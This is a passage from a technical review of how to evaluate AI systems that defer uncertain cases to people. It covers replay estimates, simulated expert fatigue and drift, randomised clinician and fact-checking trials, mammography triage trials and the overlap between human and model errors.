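The average effect is largest at 90% coverage because the policy defers the most promising cases first. Choosing the threshold with the largest average effect would mean deferring too little, since team accuracy peaks at 70% coverage. The threshold effect turns negative near that peak, between 70% and 60%, as it should if it measures the value of deferring slightly more. But the estimates are noisy. Of the threshold effects in the table, only the one at 90% coverage is significant after correction for multiple tests, even though the test set had about 5,000 tweets. Most of the threshold estimates on the real datasets were not statistically significant.

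Nobody can directly verify that accuracy would change smoothly at the threshold, but several checks can expose a problem. One is to look for an abrupt change in the number of cases on either side. Another is to repeat the calculation at a false threshold, where accuracy shouldn't jump because the decision-maker doesn't change. The galaxy images failed both checks because their scores bunched tightly around one value, so the threshold estimates for them are not very trustworthy.

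Palomba and colleagues also warn that the assumption may fail if people put extra effort into deferred cases. With live records this is partly an advantage, because the answers come from people who had just received a handover, so the jump at the threshold includes the effect of any extra care or haste. But the jump doesn't distinguish that effect from the person's ordinary skill.

### Simulating experts who tire

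Both estimates assume that deferring one case doesn't affect the outcome of another. Fatigue breaks this assumption, and replay doesn't account for fatigue either. Several groups have therefore simulated people whose performance changes. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), for example, includes tests with three synthetic experts whose availability and areas of expertise drift.

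In the fatigue-aware method that Zhang and colleagues published in April 2026, the simulated person's accuracy depends on $n$, the number of cases deferred so far in the session:

$$
\text{accuracy}(n)=
\begin{cases}
a_0+(a_{\text{peak}}-a_0)\,(n/n_1)^2 & \text{if } n\le n_1,\\[4pt]
a_{\min}+\dfrac{a_{\text{peak}}-a_{\min}}{1+e^{k(n-n_2)}} & \text{if } n>n_1.
\end{cases}
$$

Accuracy starts at $a_0$ and peaks after $n_1$ deferrals. It then declines towards $a_{\min}$, completing half the drop at $n_2$ deferrals, and $k$ sets the steepness of the decline. On the example curve described earlier, in a session of 200 cases, accuracy peaks after 5 deferrals, falls to 72.5% after 100 and is close to 50% after 150. In this model, every deferred case is equally tiring, the person never recovers within a session, and errors are equally likely on easy and hard images.

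The policy counts its deferrals and learns by trial and error, within limits on how many cases it may defer. Zhang and colleagues compared it with four earlier methods on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. They measured the area under the curve of team accuracy against coverage, on a scale of 0 to 100. When they trained every method on the fatigue pattern used in the test, the policy beat the best earlier method by 0.8 points with a person who barely tired, 3.8 with normal fatigue and 5.0 with rapid fatigue.

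Whether deferral looked worthwhile depended on the assumed fatigue curve. When the person barely tired, splitting the work between the person and the model was no better than giving it all to one of them. With normal or rapid fatigue, the team beat both the person alone and the model alone.

Zhang and colleagues made only a limited check against human data. They took a published curve from a study of mammogram reading, in which radiologists' recall (the share of positive cases they caught) fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. They applied that decline to a simulated person classifying images of colon tissue, and their policy again did best. Using the published curve makes the size of the simulated decline more plausible, but the mammogram study measured a different task with a different score, and the test used no radiologists' answers on individual images.

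### Simulating experts who drift over time

Mou and colleagues use a simpler performance function in their work on expert drift. At step $t$ of a session, the simulated expert is right with probability $p_t$, which depends only on the step. They leave the form of $p_t$ open, so they can base it on how real people perform.

For the photographs in CIFAR-10, they used the records of 2,571 crowd workers who had each labelled 200 images in sequence. Three workers supplied the curves. Worker 454 was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Worker 1004 dropped to about 15% accuracy for a stretch and recovered. Worker 54 declined in the second half and partly recovered. After training policies on simulated experts with these curves, they also replayed each worker's 200 actual answers in their original order:

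| Worker | Standard policy, simulated answers | Drift-aware policy, simulated answers | Gain, simulated answers (points) | Gain, real answers (points, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | 90.4% | 93.7% | +3.3 | +3.8 (1.7 to 6.0) |
| 1004 | 91.5% | 93.7% | +2.2 | +1.8 (0.5 to 3.3) |
| 54 | 93.9% | 94.8% | +0.9 | +0.8 (−0.3 to 1.9) |

This is a much better check than a borrowed curve, because the real answers reflect which images each worker found hard. The agreement suggests that, for this task, ignoring case difficulty had little effect on the estimated gain. The estimated accuracy itself was less reliable. With real answers, the standard policy scored 87.7%, 89.0% and 95.3%, 1 to 3 points from the simulated figures, although chance could explain differences of that size with only 200 answers per worker.

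The replay was not fully independent, since Mou and colleagues had derived each curve from the same 200 answers. All three workers were also among the only 18 of 2,571 who lost more than 10 points of accuracy between the first and second halves of their session, so gains for a typical worker would probably be smaller.

Most of the gain came from learning when in the session the expert tends to do badly. Withholding all feedback on the expert's recent answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. However, a policy that has learned one schedule can be wrong about a new one. Mou and colleagues extended the sessions ten steps beyond the training length and lowered the accuracy of simulated worker 54 by 10 points on the added steps. On those steps, the version of their policy that uses recent answers did 1.6 points worse than the standard one.

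Their chest X-ray experiment started from a study of 117,402 radiology reports, which measured how closely residents' draft reports matched the final versions at different times of the week. Because similarity between reports doesn't measure diagnostic accuracy, they kept only the pattern over time and rescaled it to between 69.5% and 88.5%, a range observed for individual radiologists. The resulting drift was too small to change the deferral decisions over the week, so they amplified it until the expert's accuracy ranged from about 50% to 100%. With this exaggerated drift, their policy raised the team's AUROC from 0.79 to 0.84 on the general curve and from 0.77 to 0.81 on the emergency department curve.

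They describe the amplified curves as a stress test, and the gains should be read that way. The result before amplification may be more useful to a hospital, because it suggests that ordinary drift need not change which cases a policy should defer. Drift would still change team error, since a radiologist who is right 70% of the time makes more than twice as many mistakes as one who is right 88% of the time.

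The third experiment, on hateful tweets, used invented accuracy curves. One fell in a straight line from 100% to 55% over ten tweets, one rose and then fell as in Zhang and colleagues' model, and one rose with practice. Each crossed the classifier's accuracy of about 88%, so the better decision-maker changed at least once during the sequence. The gains were between 0.9 and 1.4 points.

### When an estimate on paper is good enough

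Above all, replay can't capture how the model's deferral changes a person's behavior. The recorded answers usually come from people who worked without the model, or at least without knowing that it was unsure. After a handover, the same person might read more carefully, give up sooner or assume that something must be wrong. For example, the clinicians who knew the AI had abstained missed more disease, and a replay of answers they gave before seeing that message would not include the extra errors. Simulated experts have the same limitation because their accuracy varies with workload or time but not with what appears on the screen.

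The order and timing of the work also differ between the archive and deployment. An archive mixes hard cases with easy ones, while a deferral policy may send people one hard case after another. Annotators usually have no deadline, so replay counts a correct answer as a success even if in deployment it would have come too late, perhaps after an hour in a review queue.

Whether these gaps matter depends on the size of the estimated advantage. People get 15% of policy B's deferred cases wrong, and the model would get 27.5% wrong. Human error could therefore rise by 12 points, as much as recall fell in the mammogram study, and B would still be slightly better than the model alone. For policy A the figures are 30% and 32%, so a rise of just over 2 points would eliminate the benefit. B would lose its lead over A only if human error on its deferred cases rose by 10.5 points more than on A's. For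 content moderators with plenty of time, the estimate on paper is good enough to choose B over A, unless there is reason to expect B's deferrals to affect people much more than A's.

These estimates are also good enough for discarding weak candidates, since a policy that they show doing much worse than the model alone is rarely worth a trial with people. Live records can support a small adjustment to an existing threshold, because people have already worked under that policy. Neither use extends to the pilot with a few seconds to respond. Pilots at a desk might judge every recorded airspeed reading correctly, but replaying their answers would not show whether they could take over the aircraft in time.

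## Running a randomised trial of people working with a deferring model

A human-in-the-loop trial directly measures how a handover affects people. It randomly assigns participants to different versions of the system, hands cases over to them, and scores their decisions. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) ran one with 259 clinicians, reported in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*. They wanted to test replay's assumption that people who learn the model has abstained decide as they would have without any model. As mentioned earlier, the clinicians missed more disease after an abstention. Jabbour and colleagues first posted the paper in August 2025 and have since revised the analysis.

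The clinicians reviewed online summaries of 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure. The usual causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). A patient can have more than one, so the model scored each cause separately. Of its 135 predictions, 75% were right. The clinicians diagnosed each patient and chose treatments: antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD. They made every final decision, so deferring meant hiding the model's prediction, and they could overrule any prediction they were shown.

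### Choosing the arms

A trial of this kind needs three arms. In the first, people work alone. In the second, they see every model prediction. In the third, the model defers on some cases and people know it. Comparing the third arm with the first, on the same cases, shows whether the handover itself changes decisions. Comparing the third with the second shows a buyer whether deferral improves on ordinary decision support.

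If the model acts alone on the cases it keeps, participants don't need to see them. The evaluator adds the model's errors on those cases to people's errors on the deferred ones, as in the team error formula. A trial comparing policies A and B needs a deferring arm for each, because the two policies send people different cases.

### Assigning people and cases

Each clinician in the Jabbour trial saw nine patients. They saw the first three without AI, which served as the human-alone arm. For the other six, the software randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all predictions and 134 to use the deferring version.

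Randomisation ran in blocks of 90 participants, with 45 in each group. Within a block, every patient appeared equally often among the baseline cases. Without this balancing, one group could get easier patients by luck, which matters when each person sees only a few.

The case mix also needs planning. People shown only deferred cases might soon decide that the tool was useless and stop reading its messages, although this design would yield more data per hour. Jabbour and colleagues therefore drew three of the six AI cases from the 23 patients with at least one prediction marked for withholding, and three from the other 22. Clinicians in the deferring group had an average of 3.7 of 18 predictions withheld, about one in five, which is close to the 28 in 135 across all the patients.

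### Telling participants about the model

The trial tests the wording participants read about the model as well as the model itself. In the deferring group, the message "the model defers to you" replaced the score. These clinicians could not start until they had correctly answered a question about what the message meant. The correct answer was that the tool might or might not believe the patient had the condition, and that they should make their own assessment. The wrong answers were that the tool believed the condition was present or believed it was absent.

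The clinicians first heard about the tool after the three baseline cases, so it could not affect those answers. To avoid shaping expectations about the medical cases, the instructions demonstrated the tool on consumer photographs, with scores for objects such as cars. The instructions also left out some details of the study's purpose.

A hospital that deploys the tool with different wording or no training is using a different intervention from the one in the trial. Among the 78 clinicians who had used a decision support tool before, the rate of missed treatments was 2 percentage points higher after an abstention than at baseline, compared with 13 points higher among the 181 others. Familiarity may therefore help, but the experienced group was also older and had more physicians in it, and Jabbour and colleagues did not test the difference for significance.

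### Fixing outcomes and allowing for repeated answers

Investigators should name the main outcome before they see any data, because a trial with several outcomes gives them several chances to find an effect. Jabbour and colleagues preregistered diagnostic accuracy on the 28 predictions marked for withholding, but their revised paper leads with treatment accuracy and gives the diagnostic results in an appendix. Although treatment accuracy is arguably closer to what matters for patients, readers should give the preregistered result more weight than its place in the paper suggests.

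The analysis must also allow for repeated answers. A good diagnostician tends to get most of her cases right, and a confusing patient defeats many clinicians, so neither set of answers is independent. Mixed-effects models, which Jabbour and colleagues used, deal with this. A typical one for the probability that clinician $i$ is right about condition $j$ is

$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{correct}_{ij})}{1-\Pr(\text{correct}_{ij})} = \beta_{\text{arm}} + u_i + v_j .$$

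Here $u_i$ is the clinician's skill and $v_j$ is how easy the condition is to judge. The effect of an arm is its $\beta$ minus that of the comparison arm.

Treating repeated answers as independent would make the results look far too precise. The clinicians gave roughly 480 baseline answers on the 28 conditions. If these were independent, the 95% interval around an accuracy of 62% would run from about 58% to 66%. The reported interval runs from 47% to 75%, probably because 28 conditions are a small sample and some are much harder than others. Differences between arms are less uncertain than each arm's accuracy, because all the arms face the same conditions and much of the variation in difficulty cancels out.

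### Results by type of error

The false negative rate is the share of conditions present that the clinician missed or left untreated. The false positive rate is the share of absent conditions that the clinician diagnosed or treated anyway. For the 28 predictions, the results were:

| Outcome | Clinician alone | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
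| Treatment, false negatives | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Treatment, false positives | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Diagnostic accuracy | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Diagnosis, false negatives | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Diagnosis, false positives | 28% | 44% | 21% |

Wrong predictions lowered treatment accuracy by 12 points and diagnostic accuracy by 10. Withholding them restored diagnostic accuracy almost completely, and deferral looks nearly neutral on the preregistered outcome.

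The change doesn't show up in accuracy because accuracy counts both kinds of error together. If 100 conditions were present and 100 were absent, then at the diagnostic error rates in the table, clinicians alone would miss 39 and wrongly diagnose 28, a total of 67 errors. After an abstention they would miss 46 and wrongly diagnose 21, which is also 67 errors, so accuracy would be the same even though they missed seven more conditions.

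For treatment, the same imaginary group would have 71 errors at baseline, 96 with the wrong predictions shown and 83 with them withheld. Compared with showing the predictions, withholding them prevents 14 unnecessary treatments and adds one missed treatment. Compared with no AI, it adds 12 errors, of which 11 are missed treatments. Deferral therefore undid nearly all of the added overtreatment and none of the added undertreatment, which the overall recovery from 50% to 55% does not show.

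On the other 107 predictions, which both AI groups saw, treatment accuracy was 76% for clinicians alone, 81% in the group that saw everything and 83% in the deferring group. Combining these with the 28 withheld predictions, weighted by number, gives overall accuracies of about 73%, 75% and 77%. The deferring group did best overall, even though its clinicians treated the withheld conditions less accurately than they had at baseline.

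### How well the design supports the result

The most serious weakness is that the baseline cases always came first, so any change in attention or haste between the first three cases and the last six would look like an effect of the AI. False negatives in treatment rose by 10 points when clinicians saw the wrong predictions and by 11 when they didn't, but carelessness later in the survey would produce the same pattern. On the other 107 predictions, false negatives fell slightly in both AI groups. This counts against carelessness as the explanation, although the correct predictions clinicians saw could have masked a decline in attention.

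The comparison between the two AI groups doesn't have this problem, because the trial assigned participants to a version at random and both groups saw their AI cases in the same positions. The drop in unnecessary treatment, from 55% to 41%, is therefore better supported than the rise in missed treatment over baseline. A third group that worked without AI for all nine cases would have resolved the problem with the baseline comparison.

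The gap between 55% and 62% was not statistically significant, so the trial doesn't establish that withholding leaves treatment accuracy below baseline. The rise in missed treatments, from 31% to 42%, was the only significant difference among the table's six comparisons between baseline and withholding. If there were no real effects and the six tests were independent, at least one would be significant about a quarter of the time. Missed diagnoses moved in the same direction, which makes a real shift more plausible, but the result needs replication.

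Jabbour and colleagues also used the correct answers to choose which predictions to withhold. The model was right on only 10% of the 28 they withheld. Choosing this way separates how people respond to an abstention from how well the model chooses when to abstain, which is sensible for the question they asked. A real policy has only its confidence score to go on, so it would withhold many correct predictions and show some confident mistakes. The 77% is therefore probably too optimistic for a deployed system.

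Finally, the cases were vignettes. Clinicians spent about 20 minutes on the survey for a \$50 gift card, and no patient depended on their answers. They could not examine anyone, order another test or ask a colleague. In a hospital, the message might prompt those steps, in which case fewer patients would go untreated than the trial suggests.

### Automating the confident cases

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), by economists from MIT and Wharton, reports experimental results that are more favourable to deferral. In the August 2026 version of the study, online participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct classification, plus a chance of winning \$20 that grew with the accuracy of their probability estimates. The model was GPT-4o without internet access, and the experimenters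 adjusted its scores so that, for example, 70% of statements with a score of 70% were true.

In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the model's score. This gave a curve $V(x)$, the share of statements that people classify correctly when the model's probability of "true" is $x$. Following the model gives an accuracy of $x$ or $1-x$, whichever is larger, so the best policy is to automate wherever this accuracy exceeds $V(x)$. At $x=0.5$, people were right 62% of the time and the model would have been right 50% of the time, so people should decide. When $x$ was below 0.33 or above 0.69, people were less accurate than the model alone would have been.

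The second stage tested five policies on new participants, each of whom judged eight statements under every policy, in random order. The human time in the table is averaged over all statements, counting automated ones as zero.

| Policy | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| Automate confident cases, show the score on the rest | 74.9% | 20 s |
| Automate confident cases, hide the score on the rest | 74.7% | 16 s |
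| People decide everything, with one of three coarse scores | 72.5% | 45 s |
| People decide everything, with the exact score | 72.3% | 45 s |
| People decide everything, without the model | 68.9% | 48 s |

The model alone would have been right on 73.3%. Deferral beat both the model and the people working alone, which the meta-analyses described earlier suggest is uncommon. The best policy was 1.6 points more accurate than full automation and took 20 seconds of human time per statement, or about 21 minutes for each error prevented. At \$30 an hour that is roughly \$10, which is cheap if an error costs \$50.

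Agarwal and colleagues favour showing people the score on the delegated cases, but their data support this only weakly. The difference of 0.2 points could easily be due to chance, and the policy that hid the score used a fifth less human time, partly because it automated slightly more statements. Automating the cases where the model was confident mattered much more than whether people saw the score. When the model was confident, people gave too much weight to their own judgement and put in less effort, spending about 40% less time on statements the model scored as certainly true than on those it scored at 50%.

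The study is well protected against selective reporting. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024) fixed the outcomes, the numbers of participants and the rules for handling repeated answers in the pre-analysis plan for *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*. They updated the plan with the exact policies after the first stage, as they had promised. Random order also removes the weakness of the clinical trial, and the ranking held when they compared only the first policy each person encountered.

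The experiment also tests replay, because Agarwal and colleagues checked how well answers given without the model predicted accuracy under the coarse scores. For statements the model scored as likely to be false, the prediction was 61%, but people reached 73%. For those it scored as likely to be true, the prediction was 74% and people reached 78%. For the uncertain statements in between, which are the ones a deferral policy would send to people, the prediction of 64% was about right. Replay therefore underestimated accuracy only where people saw an informative score.

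How much deferral adds depends on the model. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol with web search, which alone is right on 86.4% of statements. The best policy would send 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and the gain over full automation would fall from 2.3 points to 0.4 on the same set of statements. This estimate involved no new participants and assumes that people respond to a given score as they did in 2024. Errors in the reference labels also start to matter with such an accurate model. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 of Sol's apparent mistakes and found that 12 had a wrong or ambiguous label.

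### Telling people about the delegation

In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023) included an arm that the clinical trial lacked. They recruited people online to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as dog, airplane and truck, and analysed the answers of 196. One group labelled 20 images knowing that a model had delegated them. A second group labelled images from the same delegated set without knowing where they came from. The third labelled 20 images drawn at random from the whole test set.

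The model chose which images to delegate by a form of learning to defer.

| Outcome | Told of delegation | Not told | Random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.5% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.65 | 3.62 | 3.35 |
| Confidence in own ability (1 to 7) | 5.29 | 5.37 | 4.63 |

The team's accuracy over the full test set was 80.0%, against 75.8% for the model alone and 67.1% for people alone. The model would have got 60% of the delegated images right. It must have delegated about 17% of the images, since a gain of 24.5 points on that share raises overall accuracy by 4.2 points.

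Hemmer and colleagues describe the 17-point difference between the delegation groups and the control group as an improvement in human performance, but the control group worked on different images. The model had given the delegation groups images that people find easy, and they did better on them. This shows that the policy selects well, which helps the team, but it doesn't show that delegation makes anyone better at a given image.

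The same problem affects the explanation that delegation raises people's confidence in their ability, which then improves their work. Participants rated their confidence after finishing the task, when those with easier images had good reason to feel more capable. Higher satisfaction may also come from easier work, but it still matters to an employer as long as the policy keeps sending people cases they can solve.

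Comparing the two delegation groups is the cleaner test because their images came from the same set. Knowing about the delegation changed accuracy by 0.8 points. With about 65 people in each group, the 95% interval is roughly −3 to +5 points, so a loss as large as the 7-point drop in the clinicians' treatment accuracy is unlikely on this task.

### Reconciling the experiments

These results conflict less than they seem to. Agarwal and colleagues compared whole policies, and on that measure the clinical trial also favours deferral, at 77% against 75% and 73%. The discouraging result concerns only the withheld conditions, where the clinicians became more likely to miss disease.

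That shift may depend on the kind of answer a task allows. Every photograph in the Hemmer experiment contained one of 16 objects, so participants could not respond to a delegation by reporting that nothing was there. A clinician who sees high scores for pneumonia and COPD but no score for heart failure can conclude that heart failure is absent, and may treat only the other two. Jabbour and colleagues similarly suggest that clinicians either read an abstention as the absence of a diagnosis or thought more readily of the displayed conditions. In the fact-checking experiment, even when the policy hid the individual scores, people learned that 57% of the delegated statements were true, so they would have had little reason to read a delegation as "false".

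A further trial could test this explanation by showing three groups the same withheld conditions, one group with a blank space, one with the current message and one with a score near 50%. Bondi and colleagues' wildlife experiment, which the next section describes, already compares different messages.

The policies also selected different kinds of cases. The one in the Hemmer experiment selected images that people classify well. Jabbour and colleagues selected conditions based only on the model's mistakes, and these were also hard for clinicians. Without AI, clinicians treated 62% of them correctly, compared with 76% of the rest. An abstention message may do more harm when people have little other information to rely on.

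Across the experiments, people underused good predictions. On the 107 conditions that the model did not defer, its accuracy was 91%, but clinicians who saw those predictions reached only 81% to 83%. If the model had decided these conditions itself, overall accuracy in the deferring group would have been about 84% instead of 77%. The 91% overstates the model's accuracy because Jabbour and colleagues had removed its worst predictions by hand. The result still supports Agarwal and colleagues' conclusion that much of the benefit of a deferral policy comes from the cases people never see. Similarly, in an earlier experiment by Gupta (2019) and co-authors, teams beat the AI alone when the AI delegated to people, but not when people delegated to the AI, because people judged poorly which cases they could handle.

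### Field trials of triage in breast screening

Field trials can measure patient outcomes, and the largest body of evidence comes from mammography. The Swedish MASAI trial randomised women, and radiologists read their scans as part of ordinary work. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main outcome for 105,915 women. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes the procedure in the AI group, where one radiologist read scans with a risk score of 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10.

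This is triage, which is related to deferral. The model determined how much human attention each scan received, but never cleared a scan by itself. It also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a screening that missed them and the next one, or within two years of the last screening. This is similar to team error for missed disease, because a missed cancer counts regardless of how many people read the scan or what score the model gave it. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). Gommers and colleagues had decided in advance to consider AI-supported reading no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the upper limit was just within that margin. The trial doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. Although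 it included more than 100,000 women, the comparison is based on only about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without.

Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies from 2015 to 2025, reports detection rates of 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. About two thirds of the rise in sensitivity therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening and one third from fewer interval cancers. The extra detections help if they lead to earlier treatment, but some of those cancers might never have caused harm, so only longer follow-up can show whether the women benefited.

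The same review reports 44.2% less screen-reading work, mostly because fewer scans were read twice. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of scans in the AI group went to a single reader. That averages 1.1 readings per scan instead of 2, a saving of 45%.

Replaying triage on old double readings could have predicted the saving in work but probably not the extra cancers, because a replay mostly removes the second reader's opinion and so has little scope to find cancers that both readers missed. In the GEMINI study, for example, reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, modelled triage saved 44% of the work and missed one cancer that routine reading had caught. The higher detection rate in MASAI must have come from something in the live reading, such as the detection support or closer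 attention to high-risk scans. The AI group received triage and detection support together, so the trial can't separate their effects, and a hospital that adopted only the triage might not get the higher detection rate.

*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* also gives results for a German study of 463,094 women, in which screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, at a similar recall rate. These results agree with MASAI, which is reassuring about routine use. But the study wasn't randomised, so even with this many women, differences between the women or their radiologists could account for part of the gap.

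Field studies also show when a policy moves human work elsewhere instead of reducing it. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Roy, Sossavi and Molière) concludes that triage roughly halves radiologists' workload without reducing detection. But replacing the second radiologist with an algorithm may send more disagreements to arbitration by radiologists. The paper recommends reporting sensitivity, recall and the net number of human readings together. A trial of any deferral policy could likewise count all the human work on a case until someone closes it, including second opinions and appeals.

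## Measuring human error on the hardest deferred cases

A person's average accuracy is the wrong figure to use for deferred cases, because a deferral policy picks out cases that are hard for the model, and many of those are also hard for people. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) tested GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people recruited online on nearly 1,600 questions that covered expert knowledge, fact-checking, long documents and detecting deception. On the test questions, people were right 49.9% of the time and the model 68.9%. On the questions where the model was least confident, people were right 28.4% of the time and the model 37.7%, so deferring all of those questions to people would have lowered accuracy.

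Part of the drop comes from how Xu and colleagues chose the low-confidence questions. They took the bottom 10% of most datasets but the bottom 20% of BIG-Bench, a collection of test tasks for language models on which people scored only 29.7% overall. The extra BIG-Bench questions account for about 4 of the 21.5 points, and the rest of the drop occurred within the datasets.

### Errors that people and models share

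In the same study, the model was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of questions. Together with the two overall accuracies, this gives the approximate share of questions in each combination:

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 41.0% | 8.9% | 49.9% |
| People wrong | 27.9% | 22.2% | 50.1% |
| Total | 68.9% | 31.1% | 100% |

People were right on about 60% of the questions that the model got right, but on only 29% of those it got wrong. A policy that always chose the correct answer when either the person or the model had it would reach 77.8% accuracy. The best policy based on confidence reached 69.3%, which is 0.4 points higher than the model alone. The study was far too small to distinguish that gain from chance.

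Error consistency measures this overlap. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, define it as

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of cases on which the person and the model are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if two decision-makers with the same accuracies erred independently. A value of 0 means that they fail together no more often than chance predicts, and 1 means that they always fail together. In the table, $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 63.2% and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 50.0%, so $\kappa$ is about 0.26. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of images unlike those in ordinary training data, reports values between 0.15 and 0.45 for families of vision models compared with people. The overlap is real but far from complete.

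Improving a model's accuracy doesn't reliably change how much its errors overlap with people's. Athreya and Malladi tested 45 models on recognising objects from their silhouettes. Of the 34 that were more accurate than the human observers, 30 shared fewer errors with people than people shared with one another, with a median $\kappa$ at 78% of the human level. The other four matched the human level. For a deferral policy, a model that fails where people fail is a worse partner than an equally accurate one that fails elsewhere. The high agreement among people's errors also means that a second person may correct fewer deferred cases than average accuracy suggests.

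Error consistency, $\kappa$, also varies with difficulty. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, sorted distorted photographs by how much the distortion lowered human accuracy. When the distortion was so severe that people were guessing, even the consistency between different people's errors largely disappeared. A $\kappa$ calculated on a whole dataset may therefore be wrong for the deferred cases.

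Mammography shows the same overlap among experts. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, ran Mirai, an open-source risk model, on 114,229 past mammograms and compared its scores with the radiologists' original decisions. At one threshold, the model gave low scores to 223 of the 864 cancers. Radiologists had missed 37% of those 223 and 10% of the other 641. Among healthy women, they had recalled 11.9% of those with high scores for further tests, compared with 6.8% of those with low scores. Radiologists were therefore more likely to make each kind of error where the model made the same one.

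Some datasets leave out the cases that everyone gets wrong. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) used past decisions to simulate a policy that refers uncertain mammograms to a radiologist. On data from two screening sites not used to develop the model, sensitivity rose from 87.2% for a single radiologist to 89.8% under the policy. But the data contained only cancers that screening had detected. A cancer missed by the model and every radiologist would not be included, so the simulation probably understates human error on the hardest deferred cases.

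There are exceptions. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found that an AI checked facts more accurately than people overall (87.7% against 75.1%), but people's accuracy fell less than the AI's as the AI's confidence fell. Giving people the cases where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) found that subcategories of prompts that were easier for people tended to be harder for language models, with a rank correlation of −0.64 across 19 subcategories. The prompts' writers had set out to make models fail, so this is weak evidence about the cases a model would defer in ordinary use.

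*Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* also found little overlap. The AI did badly on 7 of 30 mammograms and most radiologists were wrong on 6, but only one mammogram was in both groups. The expected overlap by chance is 1.4, so there is no sign that the AI and radiologists find the same cases difficult, though 30 cases are too few to rule it out.

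### Deferred camera-trap images

The clearest measurement of human accuracy on deferred cases comes from *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2022), which used images from Snapshot Serengeti. In that project, motion-triggered cameras photograph wildlife and volunteers label the images. About seven in ten images are empty because wind or heat set off the camera. The task was to decide whether an image contained an animal, which can be difficult when the animal is distant, camouflaged or half out of the frame.

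A group of models scored each image for the presence of an animal, and the policy deferred images whose scores fell in a middle range. Bondi and colleagues searched for the range that gave the highest accuracy, using the volunteers' past labels as the human decisions, and settled on a deferral rate of about 1%. Of roughly 150,000 test images, the policy deferred 1,297, of which 603 contained animals and 694 were empty. The model was right on 97.8% of the images it kept and would have been right on 57.7% of those it deferred.

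In the experiment, 198 people recruited online viewed 80 deferred images. The images included equal numbers of correctly identified animals, missed animals, correctly identified empty images and false alarms, so the model was right on half. Each participant saw 20 images with each of four messages. They didn't know that the policy had deferred all 80 images.

| Message with the image | Human accuracy |
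|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 56.5% |
| Both | about 59% |

The last two figures follow from the averages Bondi and colleagues report. Under every message, people did only slightly better than the 50% that guessing would give. Telling them the model had deferred raised accuracy by 3.5 points, perhaps because they looked more carefully, although the experiment didn't record how long they spent. Two wildlife experts who took the same survey also did better when they knew about the deferral.

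The clinicians in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues did worse after an abstention. The option of reporting nothing probably does not fully explain their misses, because participants in the study by Bondi and colleagues could also answer "no animal". The scores the clinicians saw for other diseases may matter more. Bondi and colleagues expect the effects of the messages to vary between datasets and kinds of user.

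Shared errors explain much of the low accuracy. When participants didn't see the model's prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the images it had classified correctly but only 50.5%, about chance, of those it had got wrong. When they saw the wrong prediction without the deferral notice, their accuracy on the misclassified images fell to 41.9%.

Because the sample was balanced, 58.4% isn't quite the accuracy to expect on the real deferred images. The model would have been right on 57.7% of those, so weighting the two rates accordingly gives

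$$0.577 \times 66.3\% + 0.423 \times 50.5\% \approx 59.6\%,$$

about 2 points better than the model's own 57.7%.

The volunteers' past labels had suggested a much larger benefit, because an individual volunteer agreed with the consensus label on 96.1% of ordinary images. The difficulty of the deferred images does not explain the whole gap between 96.1% and 58.4%, because the two figures come from different people, and some volunteers had also labelled bursts of three photographs, in which an animal might be easier to spot. Scoring the volunteers' old labels on only the 1,297 deferred images would show how much of the gap comes from selecting hard images.

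### How little the team figure moves

Suppose the camera-trap system processes 10,000 images and defers 1%. The model makes about 218 errors on the 9,900 images it keeps. The rest depends on who decides the other 100:

| Who decides the 100 deferred images | Accuracy on them | Errors on them | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
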